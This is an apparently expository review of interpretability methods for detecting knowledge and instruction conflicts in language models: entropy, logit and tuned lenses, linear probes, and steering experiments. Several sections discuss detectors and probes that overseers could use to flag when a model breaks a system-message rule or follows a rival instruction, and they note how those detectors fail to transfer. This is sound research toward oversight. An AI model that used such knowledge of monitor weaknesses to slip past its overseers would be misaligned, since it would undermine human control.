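Both measures depend on which token the observer examines. Suppose Document A says the bridge opened in June 1931 and Document B says March 1934. After "The bridge opened in", the model gives "June" a probability of 0.52, "March" 0.45 and a third token 0.03, for an entropy of 1.16 bits. Once it writes "June", which only Document A mentions, it gives 1931 a probability of 0.99, and the entropy falls to 0.08 bits. An observer who checks only the year would conclude that the model was certain, although it had given the two months nearly equal probabilities.

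Averaging entropy over the answer also hides the tie. If the answer has ten tokens and the other nine have an entropy of 0.08 bits each, the average is 0.19 bits. Using the highest token entropy in the answer would catch the tie, but would also flag harmless choices of wording, such as whether to start with "The bridge" or "It".

### A conflict that barely raises entropy

Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, report that a conflict can make an answer wrong while the model's output stays confident. They invented 1,600 identifiers, such as E000836, and gave each one a random five-digit code. They then trained small add-on weights for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct until the model could recite the codes from many different phrasings. When the prompt stated a different code, the model gave the memorised first digit about 77% of the time, but its accuracy fell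 to near chance by the fifth digit, while the entropy stayed flat throughout.

In one explanation, each learned code is a basin, a region of activation space that the computation tends to move towards. A contradictory code in the prompt pulls the activations off their path to the right basin. The output layer turns the resulting vector into token probabilities, which can be concentrated on a few tokens whether or not the activations have settled in the right basin.

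In their own figures, the entropy does rise slightly. It averaged 0.111 bits on 50 conflict prompts, compared with 0.000 when the model recalled a code without a conflict and 0.382 for identifiers it had never learned. A split of 98.5% to 1.5% has an entropy of about 0.11 bits, so most detectors would treat such an answer as confident. The average could also include a few near-ties, since five prompts at 1.1 bits and 45 at zero would give about the same average.

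Measuring the activations at the first digit didn't help much with detecting conflicts. The AUROC of such measurements was below 0.75 for conflicts, although the distance to the nearest basin perfectly separated learned codes from unlearned ones. In 96% of the conflict cases, the nearest basin was still the right one.

The conflict experiment is very artificial. It used one model with three billion parameters, and the versions that reliably recalled the codes could no longer read a code from the prompt. Liang and colleagues also tested the unmodified model on 196 ordinary factual questions, but that test was meant to distinguish successful recall from failed recall, not to create conflicts.

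*Where Knowledge Collides* found a much larger rise in entropy when both answers were in the weights. The researchers trained four models on biographies of 2,000 fictional people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about, for example, which university they attended. In GPT2-XL, an older open model, the output entropy for the people with conflicting biographies approached 1, which would mean an even split between two answers if entropy was measured in bits. It approached zero in a version trained without the second biographies. The other three models showed the same pattern. The biographies gave both universities similar support, so the two studies are compatible if entropy depends mainly on how evenly matched the answers are.

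### Reading earlier layers

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the final vector is the vector at layer $\ell$ plus everything that later layers add:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \Delta_k$$

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves out the sum and applies the output layer directly to $h_\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

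$W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, and Norm is the normalisation applied before it. At the last layer, the result is the model's actual output.

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, used the lens to follow two competing rules. They showed a model several calculations that all used the same hidden operation, such as addition, and asked it to name the operation. In a second version, one calculation used a different operation. The table gives the probabilities at some of the reported layers, from earliest to latest.

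| Layer, counting back from the latest shown | Correct rule, all examples agree | Correct rule, one false example | False rule, one false example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10th | 0.085 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| 9th | 0.232 | 0.154 | 0.126 |
| 5th | 0.624 | 0.517 | 0.297 |
| 3rd | 0.230 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Latest | 0.532 | 0.393 | 0.221 |

When all the examples agreed, the false rule's probability was 0.000 in every layer, so the single false example must have introduced the rule. The two rules are almost equally probable in the tenth layer from the end. By the latest layer, the correct rule has 0.393/(0.393 + 0.221), or 64%, of their combined probability. The false rule has the other 36%, even though most of the examples contradict it.

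The combined probability of the two rules falls from 0.81 to 0.09 within two layers near the end, then recovers to 0.61. The model probably still holds information about both rules in those layers, but either it is in a form that the output layer decodes badly or the layers briefly favour an unrelated token. The ratio between the two probabilities changes much less, so it is probably a better guide than either probability alone.

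The rival rule also affected the models' answers. One false example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across two tasks and four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When the false example turned a right answer into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, Qwen3-4B used the false operation 81% of the time.

The competition can become visible even later. *Where Knowledge Collides* found that in GPT2-XL, entropy fell similarly for the models with and without contradictory biographies until layer 40 of 48, where the two began to differ. Readings from the middle layers alone would have missed the conflict.

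### Correcting the lens with a translator

The output layer was trained on vectors from the last layer, and earlier layers may encode the same information differently. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured how far this skews the lens's results. They averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the model's average final probabilities. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the output of the smallest Pythia model they compared differed from that of a model about 75 times its size by only 0.0068 bits.

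Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents what later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the activations into the form that the output layer uses. The researchers trained both on ordinary text, without changing the model, so that the lens's probabilities match the final output as closely as possible. This greatly reduced the bias. They also found that the directions in the activations that most influenced the tuned lens tended to strongly influence the model's output.

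That training target has a drawback for studying conflicts. A lens trained to predict the final answer could show 1931 at layer 20 only because the answer is predictable from that layer, even if later layers produce it. The lens could also understate a rival answer that later layers usually discard. The plain logit lens avoids this problem because it isn't trained, but it works less well on early layers.

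The choice of lens hardly matters for some questions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used both lenses to judge whether a layer favoured the correct answer, and they agreed at least 99.2% of the time. The logit lens agreed less often with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a second prompt to decode what it contains. At middle layers, these two methods agreed on 75.6% of reasoning steps. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the lens did not, which suggests that the lens misses information more often than it indicates information that isn't there. But the two methods agreed on only 74.7% of steps at the final layer, where the lens almost exactly reproduces the model's output, so some of the disagreement must come from Patchscopes.

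### Answers that later layers overturn

The best-known use of the lens to study conflicts is *Overthinking the Truth*, by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023). They gave 11 models, all now old, up to 40 labelled examples of tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. In one condition the labels were systematically wrong. For instance, every positive sentence was labelled "negative". The examples therefore conflicted with what the models had learned about the words in training.

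Up to a certain layer, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples. After that layer, it kept rising with correct examples and fell with false ones. With false examples, the full GPT-J model was right 37.4% of the time, and switching off every layer after the 16th raised this to 47.7%. With correct examples, switching off those layers lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. The gain with false examples was much smaller in other models, and was under one point in GPT-NeoX.

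"Overthinking the Truth: Understanding how Language Models Process False Demonstrations" traces part of the accuracy lost to falsely labeled examples in the prompt to attention heads, the separate units within a layer that move information between positions. Some heads in late layers found earlier examples of the same class and copied their false labels. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with false labels by an average of 38.9%. Removing five random heads barely helped. These removals are stronger evidence than the lens readings because they show that the heads affect the answer.

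A user might relabel the categories on purpose. The later layers would then produce the label the user wanted, so a change from the middle layers' prediction does not by itself show that the later layers corrupted a correct answer.

*CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) studied 500 questions on which retrieved text conflicted with the model's memory. In 282 of them, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final answer. In 128 of those, it ranked first until the last step. The later layers seemed to replace the document's answer with a remembered one. In GPT-J they did the opposite, replacing a label's ordinary meaning with the one in the prompt. So neither the middle nor the late layers reliably show the "real" answer.

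The figure of 282 should also be compared with how often an equally plausible wrong answer ranks first at some layer, since any answer has dozens of chances to do so in a model with dozens of layers. The researchers acknowledge that some changes in rank may be legitimate steps in the computation.

### Agreement between layers as a confidence signal

If layers disagree about an answer, the disagreement might serve as a warning that needs only one run. In *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured the share of earlier layers whose leading answer $\hat{y}_\ell$ matches the final one:

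$$\text{internal consistency} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_\ell = \hat{y}_L\}$$

If 1931 leads in 20 of the 31 layers before the last, the score is 0.65. On true-or-false questions, correct answers tended to score higher than wrong ones in Llama-2 and Mistral models. Sampling 40 reasoning traces per question and giving more weight to those with higher scores improved accuracy by 1.8% to 4.9%, depending on the model. The researchers first had to correct each layer for its bias toward particular answers, because on one task the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% regardless of the question.

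Internal consistency doesn't measure how close the probabilities of the competing answers are. If 1931 had a probability of 0.50 and 1934 had 0.49 in every layer, the score would be a perfect 1.0 despite the obvious conflict.

A more recent method, from *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* by Bu, Zou and colleagues, compares the activations at each layer with those at the last layer, without decoding any tokens. It treats an answer as more certain if the similarity is stable in early layers and then rises quickly. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.78 on four sets of questions, 0.03 to 0.06 higher than semantic entropy. It also cut the computing time on some of them from about 25 hours to one.

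Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) got less encouraging results in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, where they applied the tuned lens to five models and 11 sets of multiple-choice questions. The probability of the chosen option jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. Models tended to settle on wrong answers slightly later, but the correlation was below 0.3 in 80% of the comparisons. Wrong answers also had a lower probability after the jump, so the ordinary output may already contain much of the useful information.

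The two studies may disagree because Bu's group studied written answers and Kim's group studied single-letter answers. Neither study planted contradictory documents, so their results show how well layers predict errors but not how well they predict conflicts.

### What a lead at layer 20 means

Suppose the lens gives 1934 a higher probability than 1931 at layer 20 of the bridge example, and the model then answers 1931. A natural description is that the model believed 1934 and changed its mind. Kim and colleagues also describe the lens's probabilities as indicating what the model "believes" after a layer.

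Belrose and colleagues give a reason not to treat the plain logit lens's probabilities as beliefs that change in response to evidence. If someone can predict that a forecaster will raise tomorrow's estimate, the forecaster should already have raised it today. But the lens's probabilities move in predictable directions from layer to layer, because early layers systematically favour some tokens.

Some tokens that lead at early layers are little more than defaults. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75% of the leading tokens at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, but only about a third of its final predictions. Across the models studied, later layers replaced 60% to 80% of the early leaders. Pythia also had defaults among the answer options. Its middle layers leaned towards option A on multiple-choice questions,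 and on sentiment questions they favoured "positive" until almost the last layer. An experimenter who made A the misleading document's answer could easily mistake the lean towards A for a suppressed conflict.

A year may also lead because it appears in the prompt. Belrose's group found that in two of the older models they tested, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had last read. A lead for 1934 could reflect the same tendency to repeat recent text. One check is to replace Document B with a sentence saying that the town's cinema opened in 1934. If 1934 still leads at layer 20, the lead doesn't show that the model was considering it as the date of the bridge.

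Longer answers are also harder to study because the lens reads only one token at a time. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. If a model writes years digit by digit, 1931 and 1934 share their first three tokens, so a reading taken before the first digit can't distinguish them. The observer would have to add "193" to the prompt and read the layers there. With names, the first token usually matters most. Gupta and colleagues found that it settled in later layers than the rest of the name, which fits the example of June and March. *Where Knowledge Collides* avoided the problem of shared first tokens by inventing university names that each began with a different one.

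The absence of a competing answer among the top tokens is also inconclusive. Lincroft and colleagues point out that the model may rely on information that never appears there. For instance, the activations might represent the fact that the documents disagree about a year without raising the probability of either year. Researchers can test for such information directly by training classifiers on the activations.

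Halawi's group makes a reasonable case for the lens over such classifiers. A classifier can find information anywhere in the activations, while the lens reads only along directions that the output layer also uses. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, decoded tokens show at most what an observer can recover, and the model may not have used it. If 1934 still ranks first at layer 20 after the documents are swapped, and disappears when the documents agree, then the activations at that layer probably carry Document B's date. To find out whether that information affects the answer, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

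## Classifiers trained on activations

A probe can find information that the logit lens misses, because the researcher trains it to use whatever difference in the activations best predicts a label.

### Building a probe

For the bridge example, a researcher would collect many questions and pair each with two documents, which contradict each other in half of the cases and agree in the other half. The model processes each prompt once, and the researcher saves the residual stream at one layer and one token position as a vector $h$. The last token of the prompt is a common choice because the model predicts the first token of its answer from that position. Each vector gets a label $y$, which is 1 if the documents contradict each other and 0 if they agree.

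The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight, adds a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(y=1\mid h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose $h$ had only two numbers, 2 and -1, and training had produced the weights 0.8 and 0.5 and the constant -0.2. The total would be $1.6 - 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.9$, and the probability of a conflict would be 0.71. In Llama3-8B, $h$ has 4,096 numbers. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer.

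A probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred training examples can fit its labels perfectly even if the labels are meaningless, so only its performance on prompts left out of training counts as evidence. Many researchers also penalise large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidental patterns.

*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a sufficiently powerful classifier can recover any property that could be computed from the input, which is a good reason to keep the probe simple. For example, if two documents give different years, a large network trained on the activations might compare the years itself, even if the model had not. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so if it detects the conflict, the model must have done most of the comparison. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) trains both a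 linear probe and a three-layer network to test whether conflicts are encoded linearly. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a more complex form or at another token.

### The choice of label

Suppose a model reads both bridge documents and correctly answers 1931. If the label is "conflict present", this prompt is a positive case. If the label is "the answer follows Document B" or "the answer is wrong", it is a negative case. The activations are the same each time, but probes trained on the three labels would learn different things.

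*Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio, 2026) tests whether classifiers trained to detect conflicts also detect wrong answers, and vice versa. Probes trained on Llama-3-8B to detect passages that contradict the model's memory had an AUROC close to 0.5, which is chance level, when applied to sets of right and wrong answers. In the reverse test, a classifier trained on Falcon-7B's output logits to detect wrong answers had an AUROC of 0.655 on that task but 0.517 on conflicts. Classifiers trained on Falcon-7B's activations to detect wrong answers did little better on conflicts.

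The change of dataset may explain part of this failure. The conflict probes were trained on prompts with a question and a passage, but the test prompts contained a question and an answer written by another model. Also, a false answer contradicts the model's memory only if the relevant fact is stored there. Still, the result is a good reason to test a conflict probe on errors before using it to detect them.

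Probes for wrong answers can also look better than they are when most answers are right. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, report that classifiers using the activations at the first output token predict correctness with about 75% accuracy. For Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, the figure was 75.9%, but always guessing "right" would have scored 69.9%. The AUROC was only 0.647, compared with 0.790 for a classifier given logit-lens measurements such as the entropy at each layer. (These classifiers were random forests, which combine many decision trees, so a linear probe might have used the raw activations better.)

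### Documents that contradict memory

*Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known probes for context-memory conflict. Zhao, Du and colleagues gave Llama3-8B passages that either supported or contradicted its closed-book answers, and trained probes on the activations at the last prompt token. They trained each probe 20 times with different random seeds, and no question appeared in both the training and the test data. The main results use passages in which Longpre and colleagues had swapped the names.

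Accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8, peaked at about 90% at layer 14 of 32, and then declined slightly. Laraspata's group repeated the experiment and reached only about 80%, with the peak at layer 13, so the location of the peak seems more reliable than its height.

Zhao and colleagues also trained probes on only the prompts with contradictory passages, to predict whether the model would give the passage's answer or the remembered one. Accuracy rose from layer to layer until about layer 16 or 17. From layer 20 to layer 30, a few large values made up more of the activations' total size when the model followed the passage. The researchers conclude that the model chooses a source after it has registered the conflict. The order of the peaks fits this conclusion, but a gap of two or three layers is weak evidence for it. The second set of probes could have peaked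 later because the model's choice of source is harder to predict than the presence of a conflict.

It's less clear that the first set of probes detects conflict. In the main dataset, a program had edited every contradictory passage but none of the supporting ones, so a probe could do well by detecting edited text, such as a passage about the First World War in which the United States declares war on Taiwan. Chance accuracy in the early layers doesn't rule this out, because information about the passage may need several layers to reach the last token. Llama2-7B showed the same trend on two other datasets, including the passages that Xie and colleagues obtained without swapping names. This makes editing less likely to be the whole explanation, but a probe could still be responding to implausible claims in general.

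Questions that the model gets wrong would better test whether a probe detects conflict or edited text. If the model wrongly answers from memory that Tesla had malaria, for example, the genuine biography contradicts that answer, while a version edited to say malaria agrees with it. A probe that detects conflict should flag the genuine biography, and one that detects editing should flag the edited version. Zhao and colleagues did not include edited passages that agreed with the model's memory, so their results fit either explanation.

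The probes that Yang and colleagues trained to detect contradictions between documents have a similar weakness. Conflicts that arose because evidence came from different dates, or because different things had the same name, became detectable in the earliest layers. Conflicts caused by misinformation or faulty inferences became detectable in later layers. The order was similar in GPT-OSS-20B. Yang and colleagues attribute the early detection to explicit markers, such as dates attached to the evidence, but a classifier without access to the activations could also use those markers.

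### Which instruction the model will obey

*Who is In Charge?* uses probes to study instruction conflicts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its 120,000 prompts extend the tests by Geng and colleagues. Each prompt contains two incompatible rules about language, length or keywords. In some prompts, one rule is in the system message and the other is in the user's message. In the rest, both are in the user's message, and a social cue favours one of them: a CEO against an intern, the journal *Nature* against a personal blog, or a majority of people against a minority.

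The paper calls the rule from the system message or the favoured source "primary" and the other "secondary". The label records whether the response obeyed the primary rule, the secondary rule or neither, for example because it mixed two languages. The probe predicts, from the last prompt token, which rule the model will obey, if either. It can't show that the activations represent a conflict, because all 120,000 prompts contain one.

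Performance rose steeply until about layer 10, and the AUC exceeded 0.89 in every setting. That AUC pools the scores for all three labels, which inflates it when one label is much more common than the others. If 80% of responses obeyed the secondary rule, 15% the primary rule and 5% neither, a probe that ignored the activations and always output those three percentages as its probabilities would have a pooled AUC of 0.875. The rise through the early layers shows that the activations help, but the 0.89 alone is not enough to tell how much.

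The probes for system-user conflicts and social conflicts also had different weights. The paper compares the weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the primary and secondary labels at layer 12, the system-user weights were nearly at right angles to the weights for all three social cues, while the social-cue weights were similar to each other. This suggests that different information predicts obedience in the two situations. However, the difference in weights may also reflect the prompt format, because only the system-user prompts put the rules in separate messages. Two probes with very different weights can also make the same predictions if the activations encode the same information in several ways. Testing each probe on the other's prompts would be a more direct way to check whether the same information predicts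 obedience in both situations.

A second experiment measured how much each rule contributed, through attention, to the logit of the first answer token. If the contributions are $C_A$ for the primary rule and $C_B$ for the secondary rule, the primary rule's share is

$$S_A = \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_B}$$

If $C_A$ is -0.5 and $C_B$ is 1.5, the shares are -0.5 and 1.5. Opposite signs mean one rule raises the logit and the other lowers it. The table gives results for system-user prompts and one kind of social cue.

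| Prompts | Primary share at least as large as secondary | Shares have opposite signs | Primary share positive and secondary negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| System against user | 6.52% | 25.61% | 10.92% |
| Majority against minority | 71.01% | 16.42% | 71.74% |

According to the paper's caption, every column gives a percentage of all prompts. That can't be true of the last column, because the shares have opposite signs in only 16.42% of the majority-minority prompts. The figures make sense if the last column is a percentage of the cases with opposite signs. In that case, the primary rule wins in about 2.8% of all system-user prompts and 11.8% of all majority-minority prompts.

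The paper calls opposite signs "conflict detection", which is too strong because two compatible rules might also push the first token in opposite directions, and the experiment didn't include any compatible pairs. The shares can be misleading too. If $C_A$ is -3 and $C_B$ is 1, the primary rule's share is 1.5 and counts as a win, even though that rule lowered the logit of the token the model chose.

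### Probes on unfamiliar conflicts

An overseer would need a probe that works on conflicts unlike those in its training data. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) trained probes on factual questions and tested them on programming problems. In the factual questions, the prompt contradicted what Llama 3 models had learned about capital cities and Olympic winners. In the programming problems, the model solved a Python problem, and the researchers then told it that a function or operator it had used no longer existed.

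Their description of the label is inconsistent. According to the main text, the probe predicts whether the answer relied on memory or on the prompt, but the appendix counts conflicting and true statements. The results fit the second description better. About 67% of the statements in the factual questions conflicted with memory, and accuracy at the first layer was 66% to 67%, which is what a probe would score by always predicting "conflict".

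The table shows the accuracy at some of the layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, which Bae and colleagues number from 0 to 31.

| Layer | Trained and tested on questions | Trained and tested on code | Trained on questions, tested on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 94.6% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 18 | 96.7% | 100% | 56.5% |
| 19 | 97.3% | 100% | 63.1% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 100% | 80.7% |
| 21 | 97.7% | 100% | 72.7% |
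| 22 | 98.2% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 31 | 99.4% | 100% | 50.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the 80.65% at layer 20 as the accuracy of conflict detection. But the probe did much better than chance only in a few neighbouring layers, and an overseer couldn't have identified them from the factual questions. Accuracy on those questions was highest at layer 31, where the probe did no better than guessing on code. In the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy at one layer fell to 28% because the probe had found a real difference between conflicting and true statements but mostly swapped their labels.

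The many results of exactly 50.0% probably mean that the probe gave every programming prompt the same label, since half of the statements conflicted. The probe might still have given the conflicting ones higher scores, with all scores on the same side of the cut-off. AUROC would show whether it did, but the researchers report only accuracy. A more complex probe, a two-layer network, also scored 50.0% at layer 20 of the largest model.

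*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports better transfer, though its training and test data differed less. Its probe was trained on data made for knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model's weights, and still worked well on retrieved documents. The system then marks the conflicting statements before the model answers.

### Detecting a broken rule after the answer

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection*, built a detector for finished responses. It combines the last layer's activations at the final token with their average over the whole response. A small neural network converts these numbers into a score called energy, which should be higher when the response breaks the system message's rule. For each pair of responses, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it, training minimises

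$$\max(0,\; 1 + E_{\text{follows}} - E_{\text{breaks}})$$

If the energies are -3 and -2.5, the result is 0.5, so training pushes them further apart. If they are -4 and -2.5, the result is zero and training does not change them.

On the eight kinds of rule it had seen in training, the detector's PR-AUC, which measures the share of alarms that are correct as the detector catches more violations, exceeded 0.99 in all five models. On three unfamiliar tasks from *IHEval*, it ranged from 0.87 to 0.98. Unlike AUROC, PR-AUC depends on how common violations are, and random guessing scores roughly their share of the test set. An existing detector that reads only prompts scored 0.957 on the unfamiliar tasks with Phi-3, although it flagged 91% of the compliant responses when set to catch 95% of the violations.

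The false alarm rates are therefore more informative. When set to catch 95% of violations, the new detector flagged 3% to 35% of compliant responses on familiar rules, depending on the model, and 10% to 45% on the unfamiliar tasks. Transfer was considerably better than in the programming experiment, but many of these rates are too high for routine use.

The comparison doesn't show that the activations were necessary. A program assigned the labels by checking the responses for features such as digits, capital letters and length, so the same program could catch those violations without activations. Ma and colleagues did not train a text classifier on the same responses. The non-conflicting training prompts also had an empty user message, so the detector may have partly learned whether a competing instruction was present. One of the eight pairs isn't a real conflict, because a ten-sentence response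 satisfies both "exactly 10 sentences" and "at least five sentences".

### Predicting disagreement from a single run

A probe can also learn to predict whether repeated answers would disagree, which would avoid the need to sample them. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and computed their semantic entropy. They split the scores into high and low at the threshold that made each group as uniform as possible. They then trained linear probes to predict the group from the activations of a single run, taken either just before the answer or near its end.

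The probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did only slightly worse on activations from just before the answer. Those activations don't depend on the sampling temperature, so such a probe could reveal disagreement even in a system that runs at temperature zero and always gives the same answer.

On a set of biomedical questions, probes on Llama-2-7B scored very well even in early layers, but they could have done so just by recognising the type of question. Many of the questions called for a yes or no, which leaves little room for answers with different meanings. Kossen and colleagues noticed this problem and ran a separate check on trivia questions, adding a passage in which the model could find the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and the average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's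 estimates also fell, although its training data contained no passages, so it was responding to more than the wording of the question.

The probes also predicted which answers were wrong. They did about as well as probes trained directly on correctness on familiar kinds of questions, and better on unfamiliar ones, where their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher on average, depending on the model and the length of the answers. They were still less accurate than drawing ten samples. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to read from its activations than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model.

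A probe trained to predict semantic entropy learns to miss the same one-sided conflicts that repeated sampling misses, because its training labels are computed from repeated samples.

### Ruling out other explanations

The easiest way to check whether a probe has learned what its label describes is to shuffle the training labels, retrain the probe and test it on the real labels. This shows what score a probe could get from the label proportions alone, and can reveal programming errors. But almost any probe passes this check, because the shuffled labels contain no information about the test set.

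Hewitt and Liang proposed a more demanding version in 2019, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes. They gave the inputs random labels as a separate task for the probe, then compared the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the random task}$$

If a probe scores 90% on conflicts and 85% on the random task, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and much of its success may come from memorising the inputs.

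A text-only classifier is often a stronger baseline. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of how models represent ten emotions, shows how much the choice of baseline matters.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Classifier using only the words in the text | 54.6% |
| Probe on activations at layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe beats the shuffled-label version by 53 percentage points but beats the text classifier by only 9. Most of its accuracy could therefore have come from emotional vocabulary. *Excess Separability* recommends comparing a probe with both a random-label task and the best classifier that can be built from superficial differences between the groups.

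The test data should also differ from the training data in topic and wording. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) left whole types of scenario out of training, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising familiar settings. For document conflicts, researchers could train the probe on dates and places and test it on medical advice, with passages from a different source. Using different questions for training and testing, as Zhao and colleagues did, isn't enough if the same program edited the passages in both sets.

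Finally, each conflicting prompt needs a non-conflicting partner that is as similar as possible. With instructions, swapping two numbers can be enough. "Write at most five sentences" conflicts with "write at least ten sentences", but "write at most ten sentences" is compatible with "write at least five sentences". Both pairs contain the same words, so a classifier that only counts words can't distinguish them. For the bridge documents, the non-conflicting partner would include the sentence about a cinema that opened in 1934.

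Conflicts with memory allow an even stricter comparison, because the same document can contradict one model's memory and agree with another's. If one model answers from memory that Tesla had malaria and another answers that he had cholera, the genuine biography, in which he had cholera, conflicts only with the first model's memory. A text-only classifier must give the biography the same score for both models, while probes trained on each model's own activations should flag it only for the first model.

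## Experiments that change activations

A probe that passes all these checks may still detect a signal that later layers don't use. Suppose one number in the residual stream is 1 when two documents disagree and 0 when they agree, but every later layer gives that number a weight of zero. A probe could detect every conflict from that number, even though it had no effect on the answer. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such signals "epiphenomenal". Researchers test whether a signal affects the answer by changing the signal and checking whether the answer changes.

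### Steering, patching and ablation

Steering adds a vector $v$ to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Researchers choose the strength $\alpha$, and a negative value pushes the activations in the opposite direction. They often compute $v$ as the average activation over prompts with one outcome minus the average over prompts with another. For the bridge question, $v$ could be the average activation when the model answers from Document B minus the average when it answers from Document A.

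Patching replaces an activation with one that the model computed for a different prompt. A researcher could save the activations at layer 20 when both documents give 1934, then insert them into a run where the documents disagree. If the answer changes from 1931 to 1934, the activations at that layer affect which date the model gives. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero.

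Any large change to the activations can disrupt an answer, so researchers compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. Random vectors can also have sizeable effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector lowered the share of outputs with a social event by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another, although the vector from a probe had much larger effects. A single random vector may be atypical, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five. That study also reversed the answer labels, which exposed a problem that random vectors can't reveal. Steering had a strong effect with the original labels but an average effect of zero with the reversed ones. If the steering vectors had changed only the meaning of the answer, reversing the labels should have made no difference, so the vectors probably also favoured particular labels.

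The weights of a good probe don't necessarily make a good steering vector. Suppose two groups of prompts differ on average by 2 in a number $h_1$, which has a variance of 4 within each group, and by 0.2 in a number $h_2$, which has a variance of 0.01. If the two vary independently within each group, a standard linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 20. The weight vector points almost entirely along $h_2$, although most of the difference between the groups is in $h_1$. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general version of this argument.

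*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later layers improved steering by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, with little loss in detection. Ordinary probes therefore seem to use some information that has little effect on the output.

### Which document the model follows

Assefa and Cho used steering to test what determines Qwen 0.8B's choice between two contradictory documents. They ran each of 500 questions from the FaithEval benchmark with the documents in both orders, because otherwise the first document would always give the true answer. Using some of the questions, they averaged the activations for answers from Document 2 and subtracted the average for answers from Document 1. The resulting source-choice direction at layer 13 of 24 identified the chosen document on new questions with an AUROC of 0.994.

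The measurement comes from the tokens of the answer, when the text usually already shows which document the model is following, so the direction doesn't necessarily predict the choice in advance. Measurements from the end of the prompt or the start of the response were much less accurate.

The steering experiment is more informative. Assefa and Cho scaled the vector to the size of the activations:

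$$h' = h + \delta \cdot \text{RMS}(h) \cdot \hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the source-choice direction scaled to length 1, and $\text{RMS}(h)$ is the typical size of the numbers in $h$. In a residual stream of 1,000 numbers, $\delta = 3$ would add a vector about a tenth as long as the activations. They added this vector at the last 32 tokens of the prompt and a few tokens around the start of the answer, on 100 questions, each in both orders.

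| Vector added | Answers from Document 2 | Switches in the intended direction | Opposite switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | | |
| Source-choice direction, $\delta = +3$ | 74.7% | 41 | 1 |
| Source-choice direction, $\delta = -3$ | 32.2% | 35 | 1 |
| Random vectors | 51.0% to 52.3% | | |

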